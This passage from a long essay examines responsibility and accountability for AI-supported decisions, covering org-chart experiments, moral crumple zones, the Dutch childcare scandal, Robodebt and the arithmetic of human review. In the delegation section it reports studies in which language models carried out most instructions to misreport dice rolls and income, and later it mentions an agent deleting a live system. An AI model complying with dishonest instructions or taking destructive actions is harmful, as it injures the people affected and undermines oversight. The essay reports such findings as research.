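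The usual reply to the responsibility gap is that people can be responsible for taking a risk even when they can't foresee the outcome. A lender that lets an unpredictable model refuse applicants knows that some refusals will be wrong, and it chooses how carefully to look for them. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, discuss the gap alongside the philosopher Maximilian Kiener's idea of "responsibility abundance". On that view, responsibility is hard to attribute because several people could each bear it, which brings the argument back to the problem of many hands.

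For most decision support, the reply to the responsibility gap argument seems stronger than the argument itself. Many lending models stay fixed between updates, so lenders can test them on old files before using them. A person also signs the decision, or someone has decided that no person needs to. A responsibility gap is more plausible where an error was so unusual that no reasonable test would have revealed it. Such a case resembles an unforeseeable side effect of a medicine, for which someone may have to pay compensation even though nobody behaved badly.

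Companies can also close the gap formally by naming someone as responsible. Matthew Kropp of the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), who has studied how managers treat AI agents, told Fortune (2026) that "some human person has to be responsible for that process". This is sensible advice about assigning work, but it doesn't fully answer Matthias, because blaming the named person is still unfair if they cannot control the system.

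### When the AI is an "employee"

Some companies give AI agents a name, a job description and a place on the organisation chart. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass describes a company with an agent called Kevin. When something goes wrong, people there ask why Kevin made a mistake.

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, tested whether presenting AI as an employee or teammate changes how people check its work. They surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance, of whom 23% said their company listed AI agents on an organisation or workflow chart and 31% said its leaders presented AI this way.

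The researchers then invited the same people to an experiment, and 813 completed it and passed an attention check. Each had 20 minutes to find errors in up to five documents. The human resources managers all received the same job descriptions and the finance managers all received the same budgets, with errors planted in both. A randomly assigned third of the participants read that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents, another third that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee reporting to them, and the remaining third that the drafts came from Alex, a human employee reporting to them.

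Across all the managers, calling the AI an employee instead of a tool made no significant difference to how well they checked, how often they asked for another review when asking could have a downside for them, or how much responsibility they took.

The result that attracted attention concerns the managers whose companies already had AI agents on a chart. In this subgroup, those who read about the AI employee scored 16% lower at finding errors than those who read about the AI tool. The score, called F1, combines the share of real errors that a manager caught with the share of her flags that were real errors. If a document contains ten errors and she makes six flags, four of them right, the two shares are 40% and 67%, and

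F1 = 2 × 0.40 × 0.67 ÷ (0.40 + 0.67) = 0.50.

The subgroup's average fell from 0.44 to about 0.37. The share of errors that managers caught fell slightly more proportionally, from 37% to about 30%, a drop of roughly a fifth.

Managers in this subgroup also shifted responsibility away from themselves when the AI was an employee. Asked to divide 100 points among themselves, their team, their company's leaders and the AI system, they gave themselves about 9 points fewer and the AI about 8 more.

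They were also more likely to ask for another review, with the share rising from 50% to 72%. Wiles sees this as avoiding work, and says in HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* that managers are "kicking it down the road". But the experiment rewarded managers who asked for another review after catching fewer than half the errors, and penalised those who asked after catching more. Since managers caught only about 40% on average, asking was often the right choice. By the study's measure, the subgroup's choices about whether to ask were right about 17 percentage points more often when they read about an AI employee. So these managers checked less well, but they also seem to have been better at recognising when someone else should look. Whether this harms a company depends on how carefully the next reviewer checks.

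### Doubts about the subgroup

The subgroup is small. If it made up 23% of the final sample, only about 60 of its managers saw each label. The subgroup differed from the other managers in error-finding and review requests at the 5% significance level, but the shifts in responsibility were significant only at the 10% level.

Wiles and colleagues randomised the labels but not which companies put AI on their charts. The companies that did were larger and more often in technology or finance, and their managers were less senior. The researchers checked whether company size, the technology industry or daily use of AI could produce the same pattern, and none did. But companies that chart their AI agents may differ in unmeasured ways, such as how good their agents are. A manager who has worked with a reliable agent for a year has some reason to check less.

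It also matters whether the researchers planned to look at this subgroup before they saw the data, because anyone who compares enough subgroups will eventually find a difference by chance. The experiment's public registration (Bedard, 2026, *AI Framing and Review Behavior*) lists error detection and requests for review among the outcomes but does not mention organisation charts. The detailed analysis plan is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it mentions them.

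The descriptions differed in more than the label. Managers in the tool group read that they had recently started using the tool and had drafted the documents with it. Those in the AI employee group read that ALEX-3 had joined their team six months earlier, appeared on the organisation chart and had written the drafts itself. The six months alone probably don't explain the result, because the human Alex had been there for six months too and managers did not check his work less well.

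Wiles and colleagues marked their March 2026 draft, which gives these details, as preliminary. HCAMag reports the same 16% from the version they published in July. BCG employs three of the four researchers, and its *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) summarises a related magazine article. The summary reports 18% fewer errors among "more than 1,200 managers" but doesn't mention that the average manager showed no such effect. On this evidence, an organisation that has never put an AI agent on its organisation chart has little reason to expect that a name alone would make its managers careless.

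### When people take more responsibility

Nyilasy and colleagues found an effect in the opposite direction. In four studies with 1,801 participants, people read about a team that processed bank loans, made up of either two people or one person and an AI system. An internal investigation had found that the team made a mistake, but nothing in the story showed which member had caused it. Participants divided responsibility between the two members on a scale from 0 to 100. Some imagined being on the team, while others judged a stranger.

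| Person judged | The team's mistake | Responsibility with a human colleague | Responsibility with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Discriminatory lending | 41 | 48 |
| An employee | Falsified client finances | 51 | about 65 |
| An employee | Wrong file numbers | 54 | 65 |
| Participant | Loans too large to repay | 48 | 59 |
| A person called Jo | Discriminatory lending | 55 | 64 |
| Participant | Discriminatory lending | 45 | 56 |

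In every comparison, people assigned 7 to 14 points more responsibility to the human when the teammate was an AI. This is surprising because people usually avoid blame, and an AI would seem easy to blame. Even so, participants paired with an AI in the first study gave it slightly more than half of the responsibility.

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy. People see an AI as working within limits set by others, so they assume that the human had more freedom to question or change the outcome. In the study that measured perceived autonomy, it statistically accounted for about 5 of the 12 points. Participants' views on whether the AI had anything like a mind did not account for the effect. However, participants rated autonomy and responsibility in the same questionnaire, so some may have adjusted one answer to fit the other. The researchers did not preregister the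 studies, and no participant had made a real mistake or faced a penalty for admitting one.

### How both results could be right

Wiles and colleagues mainly compared an AI "employee" with an AI tool, whereas Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI with a human colleague. The two results would both be true if an officer took most responsibility for work she did with a tool, less for work by an AI "employee" and least for work by a colleague.

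The experiment with Alex and ALEX-3 also included a human employee, so it partly tests this explanation. These are the points out of 100 that managers gave themselves, estimated from the figures in the March draft.

| Managers' companies | AI tool | AI employee | Human employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI agents on charts | 62 | 62 | 56 |
| AI agents on charts | 51 | 42 | 57 |

At companies without AI on their organisation charts, managers took about 6 points more responsibility for an AI employee's work than for a human's, in line with what Nyilasy and colleagues found. At companies with AI on their charts, they took 15 points less. So the choice of comparison cannot fully explain the results, although the second figure comes from few managers and could change considerably in a larger study.

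Perceived autonomy may explain the rest. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that their effect could reverse if people believed the AI had broad authority of its own, and a place on the organisation chart may encourage that belief. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* (Liu and Li, 2026) provides some support. Liu and Li gave 300 adults one of three versions of a story about a legal decision that had turned out badly. In the first, the AI only searched documents. In the second, it recommended a decision that the human reviewer could inspect and reject. In the third, it did most of the analysis and the reviewer mainly looked for obvious procedural errors. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants' rating of the reviewer's responsibility fell from 5.6 to 4.4 and then 3.9, while their rating of the AI's responsibility rose from 2.0 to 3.2 and then 4.8. The stories changed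 the AI's role, the reviewer's authority and her chances to intervene all at once, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most.

The tasks differed as well. The managers had just spent 20 minutes checking documents and may have known they had done it badly. They answered the question about responsibility afterwards, so some may have shifted blame to the AI because they had missed errors, rather than missing errors because they felt less responsible. Nyilasy's participants had only read a story. They also had to divide responsibility between two parties, while the managers could give some to their team or their leaders. Managers gave their team about 12 points more when the drafts came from the human Alex than when they came from a tool.

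This suggests that how AI affects officers' sense of responsibility depends on the role the lender gives it. An officer who uses a score as one fact among many will probably feel that the decision is hers. If the lender introduces the software as a colleague that handles small loans, an officer may come to see its mistakes as somebody else's.

### Asking a machine to do something dishonest

Responsibility can also weaken when someone delegates a task with instructions vague enough to leave the dishonest part unsaid. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* with a game in which people reported ten rolls of a die. They earned one cent for reporting a one and six cents for reporting a six, whatever the die had shown, so they could earn more by lying.

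When people reported their dice rolls themselves, 95% were honest. Others had to delegate the reporting to a simple program, and their honesty depended on how they gave it instructions.

| How people gave instructions | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| No delegation, reporting in person | 95% |
| Writing a rule for each number on the die | about 75% |
| Choosing example data for the program to learn from | about 50% |
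| Setting a dial between "maximise accuracy" and "maximise profit" | about 15% |

Someone who writes the rule "if the die shows a one, report a six" has spelled out the lie, while someone who turns the dial towards profit can seek the same result without saying how the program should get it. Köbis and colleagues argue that this makes cheating morally easier. A second study, in which people could choose whether to delegate, found nearly the same percentages among those who delegated. The researchers also asked participants about their moral feelings but found no clear pattern, so the experiments show more about what people did than about how responsible they felt.

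The 15% figure should be read with care because the researchers counted every setting except full accuracy as at least partly dishonest. Some participants may have chosen the middle of the dial without meaning to ask for a lie. But managers often set goals of this kind. A head of lending who tells software to maximise profit has not told it to turn away applicants from poor districts, even if doing so turns out to be profitable.

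Using a machine did not always make people less honest than using a person. When participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and the rate was similar for human and AI agents. In a similar game about declaring income for tax, the difference was small, with people wanting an AI to declare 82.9% of their income and a human to declare 85.0%.

The larger difference was in how often agents obeyed. Human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, although they lost money by refusing. The language models carried out about 60% in the tax game and 95% in the die game. An organisation that replaces staff with software can therefore lose people who would have refused, even if managers ask for nothing worse than before. An explicit ban on misreporting, added at the end of the user's instructions, reduced the models'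 compliance more than general reminders to be honest. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer systems have replaced, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. The point about vague goals does not depend on the model, because it concerns what people ask for.

These were anonymous games for small sums, without a boss or an auditor. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. A written instruction to "maximise profit" could help an investigator, though it would also let the head of lending say he never asked for anything improper.

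### Blame that lands on the nearest person

The person closest to a failure may take the blame for decisions that others made further up the chain. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. As EPIC summarises the idea, a moral crumple zone protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

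Elish developed the concept by studying well-known accidents and the press coverage that followed. Memex's *Moral crumple zones*, a newspaper column by John Naughton, lists as examples the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France airliner and the safety driver of an Uber test car. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a valve stuck open, but the operators thought it had closed because of an indicator light, which showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The plant and the airliner used conventional automation without machine learning, so these two cases are evidence about automated systems in general.

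An operator can have limited control and still make a serious mistake. In 2018, the safety driver in an Uber self-driving car looked away from the road before the car hit a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors charged her but not the company, which had asked her to stay alert alone for hours in a car where she almost never had to intervene. The idea of a crumple zone is most useful as a reason to examine the conduct of both the operator and the company. It would be a poor excuse for anyone who had the time, information and authority to prevent the harm.

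The bankers who had to explain an automated system's refusals to customers were in a similar position, though on a smaller scale. Nyilasy and colleagues' results suggest how such blame arises. If people assume the human had more freedom than the AI, they will blame her when nobody knows what happened, even if the organisation had left her little freedom.

### How jurors judge a doctor who disagrees with AI

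A radiologist usually has the authority to disagree with software, but doing so can expose her to more blame. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. They read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a chest abnormality, then decided whether she was liable. The researchers varied whether she had used AI and what it had found.

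| Brain-bleed case | Participants who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often it missed abnormalities | about 33% |
| AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. She looked worse when the AI found the bleed, perhaps because that made the bleed seem easy to see. The lead researcher, Michael Bernstein, thinks people tend to assume that AI gets everything right. That would explain why information about its errors helped the radiologist, though jurors may instead have concluded that a bleed software often misses is hard to find.

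The experiment's findings give doctors a reason to follow a positive AI result even when they think it is wrong. If a radiologist dismisses a warning that turns out to be correct, she is more likely to lose in court than if she had never used the software. If she accepts a false warning, the patient may have an unnecessary scan, but few people sue over one. The study did not test how jurors would judge that second mistake. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, cite other American experiments in which lay jurors were more likely to hold physicians liable for rejecting AI advice. Real juries also hear witnesses and deliberate before they decide.

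How the hospital organises the work can also change the verdict. In a later experiment with nearly 300 mock jurors, reported in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, the AI flagged a brain scan as abnormal but the radiologist judged it normal. She missed the same bleed in both versions of the case, but 75% of jurors blamed her when she had read the scan only once, after the AI, compared with 53% when the procedure had her read it twice. The researchers did not test why. Jurors may have taken the second reading as a sign of care, or as evidence that she had formed her own view.

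## Accountability: who must explain a decision and can correct it

A patient who sues a radiologist over a missed brain bleed can make the radiologist explain in court why she disagreed with the software, and the jury can award damages. But an applicant who is refused a loan because of a poor score may never reach anyone who can explain the decision or change it.

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relationship between an actor, who must explain their conduct, and a forum, which can judge it. The forum might be a manager, a court, a parliament or an auditor. Bovens includes consequences in the definition because without them the actor is only volunteering information. These consequences can be informal, such as having to defend a decision on television, and somebody other than the forum can impose them. For example, an ombudsman usually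 cannot force an agency to change anything, but parliament can put pressure on the minister after reading the ombudsman's report.

By this definition, transparency alone does not make an agency accountable. An agency that publishes a description of its algorithm gives outsiders useful information, but no particular body has to examine the description, and the agency may never have to answer questions about it.

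### Four questions about an AI-supported decision

Bovens's definition raises four questions about any AI-supported decision: who must explain it, to whom, with what records, and with what consequences. The small-business lender could answer all four when it refused the baker. The appeals desk could review the whole file and reverse the supervisor's refusal.

Software can interrupt this process at several points. Suppose the lender buys its risk score from a vendor, uses it as a filter, and refuses the florist. When he calls, an officer has to explain a refusal she did not make. Her screen shows a risk of 12% but doesn't show that his two bad months last spring produced that figure, so he doesn't learn that he should mention his operation.

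The head of lending could ask the vendor how it calculated the figure, but the vendor may cite trade secrecy, as the credit agency SCHUFA did. The lender then owes the florist an explanation, but the vendor holds the evidence for it. Many British councils have been in this position. According to the campaign group Big Brother Watch, one in three councils at one time used secret models, bought from private companies, to assess the risk of fraud in claims for housing benefit and council tax support.

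The analyst who built the lender's model never meets the florist. If her training data included too few businesses that had recovered from a temporary closure, his complaint could help her find the problem. But the complaint goes to an officer who has no reason to forward it and may not know that the analyst exists.

The florist can still appeal. If the appeals desk reads his hospital letter and can overrule the filter, he may get his loan even though nobody has explained the score. If the desk consults the same score, it will probably repeat the mistake. A lender that can't improve both its explanations and its appeals desk should probably start with the appeals desk. The florist needs some explanation to know what to appeal against, but even a perfect one won't help him much if nobody can change the decision.

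### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance and later reclaims any money they were not entitled to. From 2011, the tax authority's benefits office focused increasingly on fraud, partly because of political choices, and in 2013 it introduced a risk classification model. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), describes the model in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020). Analysts trained this learning system on examples of correct and incorrect applications. It gave each application a score between 0 and 1, based on several dozen indicators, including the distance between home and the childcare provider and whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

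Staff manually reviewed the applications with the highest scores. They could not see which indicators had produced a score, so they did not know why the model had selected an application.

The model changed which applications a person examined, but officials still decided what each parent received. They applied the law very strictly. In a letter to parliament, *Kamerbrief inzake Voorstel van het lid Alkaya (SP)* (2021), the finance ministry said that until October 2019, officials could reject a whole application if some information was missing or the parent had not paid a small part of her own contribution.

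Suppose a low-income mother had childcare costs of €12,000, of which the state paid 96% (€11,520) and she had to pay €480. If she paid €40 too little, the office could demand the full €11,520 back. If an official had also labelled her a fraudster, a debt above €3,000 was enough for the office to assume intent or gross negligence and refuse to let her repay in instalments, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021).

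Comparing the model with a lottery separates its effects from those of law and policy. If the office had chosen applications by lottery, foreign parents would have faced reviews only in proportion to their numbers. The AP found that using citizenship as an indicator was unlawful and discriminatory. The office had dropped this indicator in October 2018, but only because it no longer improved the predictions. A later analysis found that another indicator, linked to the Dutch citizen service number, also had a discriminatory effect. The people selected were often single, on low incomes and without Dutch nationality. The model therefore affected who faced a review, but the all-or-nothing rule would still have applied to anyone picked by lottery.

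The benefits agency's own study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), supports this distinction. Staff compared 1,200 applications that the model had selected with 1,200 that the agency had selected in other ways, and found no sign that the model-selected applications were treated more harshly. For example, when parents did not fully answer a request for documents, officials sent a reminder to 32% of those the model had selected for childcare review, but to only 7% of those selected because they received large benefits.

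The agency's own employees went through the files for the study, although two outside professors checked its design and results. The comparison group for rent benefits, which the model also covered, turned out to be unsuitable. The study did not assess whether officials had been right to cut anyone's benefit.

Officials reduced or stopped 60–70% of the nearly 93,000 childcare and rent applications that the model selected. The rate was high partly because it took so little for an application to fail. The office also added review outcomes to the model's training data, so the model could learn from a strict policy to select more parents like the mother who was €40 short, even though nobody had programmed it to be strict.

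The model selected more than 80,000 people, of whom about 5,500 are recognised victims of the childcare scandal. By June 2021, 19,000 parents had already received compensation, so the model must have selected fewer than a third of the victims. Officials also reviewed parents, without using the model, because their childcare provider was under investigation. Amnesty itself calls the model a "small but important" part of the scandal.

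A parliamentary inquiry, *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), spread the blame much more widely. It found that the cabinet and parliament had passed flawed laws that treated mistakes as fraud, that agencies had acted unlawfully, and that administrative courts had ignored consequences they knew about. The government also expected fraud detection to pay for itself, which gave officials a reason to reclaim money even with little evidence of fraud.

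Several warnings reached people who could have acted on them. In April 2017, an informant told the AP that the benefits office recorded second nationalities and might be checking foreign parents more often. When the AP asked about this, the tax authority replied in July that it had no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. The director of the benefits office did not admit until April 2019 that this answer was wrong or incomplete. In August 2017, the National Ombudsman also criticised the office's disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families, but strict enforcement continued for another two years.

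Parents had even less chance of getting an answer. Amnesty reports that those who asked which document was missing often got no reply. This may help explain why the model's 93,000 selections led to only 3,700 formal objections and 334 court appeals, though some parents may have accepted the decision.

The parents suffered the consequences first, and some lost their homes. The cabinet promised at least €30,000 to every parent the office had wrongly accused of fraud, then resigned in January 2021. The AP fined the tax authority that December. These are consequences in Bovens's sense, but they came years after the decisions, and taxpayers ultimately paid both the compensation and the fine.

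### Robodebt in Australia

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used the Robodebt scheme to recover supposed overpayments to welfare recipients, some dating back to 2010. The scheme did not use AI. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the official inquiry described its automation as a rigid "system of business rules". Robodebt is still relevant to AI decision support because accountability can fail in the same ways with either technology.

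The scheme relied on income averaging. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the department received annual figures from the tax office. It divided the annual income by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight. This works for someone with a steady wage, but not for the many people on benefits who work for only part of the year.

Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half a year and then lost her job. For the other 13 fortnights, she truthfully reported no income and received benefits. Her annual income of $26,000 averages out at $1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden $1,000 in each fortnight on benefits. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned, she seems to owe

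13 × $1,000 × 0.5 = $6,500,

although she owes nothing.

The department averaged people's income instead of checking what they had actually earned, and recipients had to disprove the result. Clarke, Michael and Abbas (2023) report that recipients had to produce documents for income from years earlier, and that the department recovered the alleged debt if they could not. Someone whose old employer had closed might have no way to get the payslips.

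The department was supposed to give vulnerable recipients extra help or exclude them from the scheme. But staff were inconsistent in adding vulnerability markers to recipients' files, and the markers often lapsed, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later recommended that these markers never expire automatically and that staff speak to the recipient before removing one.

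The most important warning came in November 2014, before the scheme began, when a different department, Social Services, obtained legal advice that averaging "did not accord with legislation". According to the legal magazine LSJ, the royal commission found no evidence that anyone passed this advice to Human Services at the time. But in January 2015, the minister for human services was told in a briefing that the law might need to change.

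Later warnings were public. The scheme had drawn heavy criticism by the end of 2016 but continued until November 2019, according to an overview by the financial regulator APRA (2024). Community Legal Centres Australia adds that a tribunal ruled against averaging in many individual cases and that several oversight bodies held inquiries. Each ruling could help the person who had appealed, but the department kept averaging everyone else's income.

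The government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to the trade publication Mortgage Business. It wrongly recovered over $750 million from 381,000 of them, an average of nearly $2,000 each (The New Daily reported the total in 2023). Ministers and senior officials did not have to explain themselves to a royal commission until after August 2022, almost three years after averaging stopped. The commission's report concluded that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money", a passage the Prime Minister of Australia quoted on the day the report appeared.

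Automation made it possible to raise false debts on this scale. If an officer had needed an hour to investigate each case, staff numbers would have limited how many people the department could pursue. But the error was in the averaging rule, and officers applying it by hand would have produced the same false debts more slowly. The news site BTW Media points out that Robodebt had several versions, beginning with a manual one in 2015, and that later versions involved staff more. Averaging was still unlawful when staff were involved.

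The decision to use that rule was a failure of management and politics. The royal commission criticised the scheme's haste, the lack of interest in whether it was legal, and how far public servants went to oblige ministers. Australian officials could have prevented the false debts by following the legislation, whereas Dutch officials did much of the harm by applying theirs too strictly. Requiring staff to check whether a system's output is lawful would therefore have helped more in Australia than in the Netherlands.

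### Accountability sinks

Both schemes continued for years while people complained about them. In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the economist Dan Davies calls arrangements that make this possible "accountability sinks". In an accountability sink, feedback from the people affected by a decision cannot change how the system works.

The blog A Working Library gives the example of a hotel executive who cuts the cleaning staff to save money. A guest arrives to find her room isn't ready. The clerk can offer her a voucher but not a room, and she cannot reach the executive. The clerk may well take the blame, as in a moral crumple zone, but blaming him does not reverse the staffing cut.

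An accountability sink can form even in a small group of people who mean well. An essay by 250bpm describes a hypothetical couple who take weekly turns to wash the dishes to stop quarrelling about it. When one falls ill, the dishes pile up, and the other doesn't feel responsible because it isn't their turn. The rota has replaced a judgement that one of them would otherwise have made.

Robodebt shows that a right to appeal does not prevent an accountability sink. Recipients could win at a tribunal, but their wins did not change the rule. At the lender, by contrast, the appeals desk's reversals led the credit-policy team to change the lending rule. An organisation can test for this by checking what it changed after each of its last ten justified complaints.

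Taking judgement away from individuals can still be useful. The couple adopted the rota because it ended their quarrels, and a fixed lending rule stops an officer from approving a loan for a friend. The lender can keep these benefits without giving officers back all their discretion, as long as somebody who sees the complaints has the power to change the rule.

### When software makes decisions easier to check

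Software can also improve accountability, because it can leave records of how it worked and investigators can test it. The best evidence comes from the Dutch benefits office, where the AP and the finance ministry later tried to reconstruct what the model and the staff had each done.

| Practice | What investigators could find | What they could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Risk model from March 2016 | Training results and lists of indicators with their weights | Citizenship was an indicator until October 2018 |
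| Risk model before March 2016 | No documentation of its training | Nothing beyond the office's own statement that it had used citizenship since 2013 |
| Monthly searches by nationality, which staff requested | The request form, but no results | That staff had asked for the searches, but not how often they ran or what anyone did with them |
| Placing people on a watchlist by hand | Who was on the list | Not why officials had listed one person and not another |

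The AP used the model's records to disprove what the tax authority had told it in 2017. Nobody could check the watchlist this way, although everyone on it faced a manual review whenever they applied for a benefit or changed an application. In this respect, the model was easier to audit than the officials who worked alongside it, provided that someone had kept its records.

Investigators can also test a model in ways they cannot test a person. They can submit the same application with and without "Dutch citizen" and compare the scores, but an official cannot forget the first decision before making the second. If the lender discovers that its software exaggerated the risk of temporary closures, it can rescore all 4,000 applications the filter refused last year and find everyone affected. Finding everyone a prejudiced officer had refused would be much harder.

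Explaining scores is easier for groups than for individuals. The finance ministry told parliament that it could not say how much any one indicator had raised a score, because the indicators influenced one another and their weights kept changing. But it could examine the 1,000 highest scores in one month of 2019 and see which characteristics were over-represented. Such an audit can reveal discrimination without fully explaining any individual parent's score.

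Investigators elsewhere have also learned a great deal from documentation, but a test cannot hold anyone to account if only the organisation that ran it sees the result. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports that records of a Danish model that looked for people falsely claiming to be single showed that inputs about housing and residence weighed heavily in its predictions. In Britain, the campaigners at Big Brother Watch had to obtain internal documents that the department had not volunteered. These showed consistent disparities in a model that scores almost a million requests for benefit advances a year. Computer Weekly reports that Big Brother Watch and another organisation accuse the department of building a "wall of secrecy".

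Checking Robodebt's central rule against the case of one person with irregular earnings would have shown that it failed. The royal commission recommended that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language, give people a clear way to challenge them, and make the underlying rules available to independent experts.

Amnesty International (2026) considers such measures inadequate. It wants governments to ban risk profiling in social security fraud detection, migration and crime control. The ban would cover both systems that learn from data and those that follow fixed rules, even when a person makes the decision. Amnesty argues that data about people always reflect past injustice and that no technical change can remove this. The Dutch case gives the argument some support, because removing citizenship from the model would have left another discriminatory indicator in place.

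But a ban on profiling software would not by itself make selection fair. According to Amnesty's own 2021 report, Dutch officials investigated all 6,047 applicants of Ghanaian nationality after a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people of that nationality. The officials found these applicants by searching a database, without using the risk model. An agency that stopped using models would still have to choose whom to check. Random selection would be fairer, but it would probably find fewer errors for the same amount of work.

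### When the vendor holds the evidence

To reproduce a past decision, an investigator needs the system that made it, and an organisation that rents its AI may not have that system. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026), Jankov and Piernot argue that EU law is making it clearer which organisation must explain a decision, but that this organisation often lacks the evidence to do so. Companies often log what they send to an AI service and what comes back, but they may not record the model version, the instructions and documents the model received, or the threshold that turned its answer into a refusal.

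Suppose the filter refuses the florist in March because it puts his risk at 12%, and he complains in September. The lender still has his data and the score, but the vendor replaced the model in June. The lender submits the same data and gets 8%, which is below its cutoff. It cannot tell whether the old model was wrong, the new one is wrong, or somebody changed a setting. It can still approve the loan, but it cannot explain the original refusal or find other applicants with the same problem.

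AI agents make such records more important. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) argues that no single party controls everything that leads to an agent's action, that agents act too fast for people to intervene, and that the law still assumes a sequence of human decisions. It adds that the EU has delayed meaningful enforcement of its AI Act until 2027–2028 and withdrawn a proposed directive on liability for harm from AI.

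Their own analysis suggests that "vacuum" may be too strong. They point out that when an agent deletes a company's live system, people have set its permissions, designed its training and approved its use. An investigator with good records could question each of them, so this is the problem of many hands rather than a new kind of gap.

The EU court's SCHUFA ruling has narrowed the gap for credit scores by making the agency that calculates an influential score answerable for it. In other cases, much depends on the contract. The lender could require its vendor to record every change to the model, keep old versions for as long as applicants can complain, and let an independent auditor examine them. On a smaller scale, the municipality that assessed its recruitment tool made the vendor disclose which answers human evaluators had scored. A large bank can probably insist on such terms, but a lender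 with 20 officers may have to accept the vendor's standard contract.

Keeping full records also means keeping more personal data. The Dutch official who deleted the results of the nationality searches said he did so to comply with data protection guidelines. Because he had deleted them, the data protection authority could not find out how the office had used them.

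## Human review as a safeguard

Good records usually help only after a decision has done harm. To stop mistakes earlier, organisations have an employee check the software's output and sign it. The employee will miss some mistakes and sometimes flag correct output, and the organisation can measure how often each happens.

### When review removes more errors than it adds

Suppose software processes 10,000 cases and gets 4% of them wrong, producing 400 errors and 9,600 correct outputs. Reviewers look at every case and catch some of the errors, but they also wrongly reverse 1% of the correct outputs.

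| | No review | Reviewers catch half of the errors | Reviewers catch a fifth of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software errors that remain | 400 | 200 | 320 |
| Correct outputs wrongly reversed | 0 | 96 | 96 |
| Total errors | 400 | 296 | 416 |

Reviewers who catch half of the errors cut the total by about a quarter, but those who catch only a fifth make things worse. To do any good, they have to catch more than 96 of the 400 errors, or 24%. In general, if the software's error rate is e, reviewers catch a share c of its errors, and they wrongly reverse a share r of its correct outputs, then review reduces errors when

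c × e > r × (1 − e).

In experiments, reviewers have caught more than 24% of errors in some cases and less in others. Managers who checked documents for planted errors found about 40% of them. In the mammography study described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, moderately experienced radiologists rated only 24.8% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion they were given was wrong, and inexperienced radiologists did worse.

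Human review becomes harder to justify as software improves. If the software's error rate falls from 4% to 1%, it makes only 100 errors in 10,000 outputs. Reviewers who still reverse 1% of the correct outputs add 99 errors, so they have to catch 99 of the original 100 just to match the software's accuracy. An organisation that upgrades its software without changing its review may therefore make less accurate decisions than the software would alone.

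An organisation could make reversals more reliable by requiring a second opinion on each one. Suppose the second opinion stops four in five of the wrong reversals and none of the right ones. In the original example, reviewers who catch only a fifth of the errors would then leave 339 errors instead of 416.

Some errors also matter more than others. A benefits agency might consider wrongly refusing a family three times as bad as wrongly paying one. If all of the software's errors were wrongful refusals and all of the reviewers' errors were wrongful payments, even reviewers who caught only a fifth of the software's errors would reduce the harm from 1,200 units to 1,056.

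Reviewers' confidence is a poor substitute for these measurements. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong without any warning. Participants who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not have revealed the defects, and others saw evidence of them but misread it.

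### Which cases reach a reviewer

Few organisations can review every case, so software often selects the ones people see. Suppose software decides 10,000 cases and gets 400 wrong, and reviewers see the 1,000 cases with the lowest confidence scores, which include 250 of the errors. If reviewers catch half of those errors and wrongly reverse 1% of the other 750 decisions, about 283 errors remain. That is slightly better than reviewing all 10,000 cases at the same rates, for a tenth of the work. But even perfect reviewers would leave 150 errors uncorrected, because they never see those cases.

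Sending reviewers the outputs that the software marks as uncertain works only if its mistakes are among them. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), which examines how public services check AI, concludes from a small experiment that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, so appointing competent people isn't enough. The experiment covered one model and one task and did not observe any reviewers.

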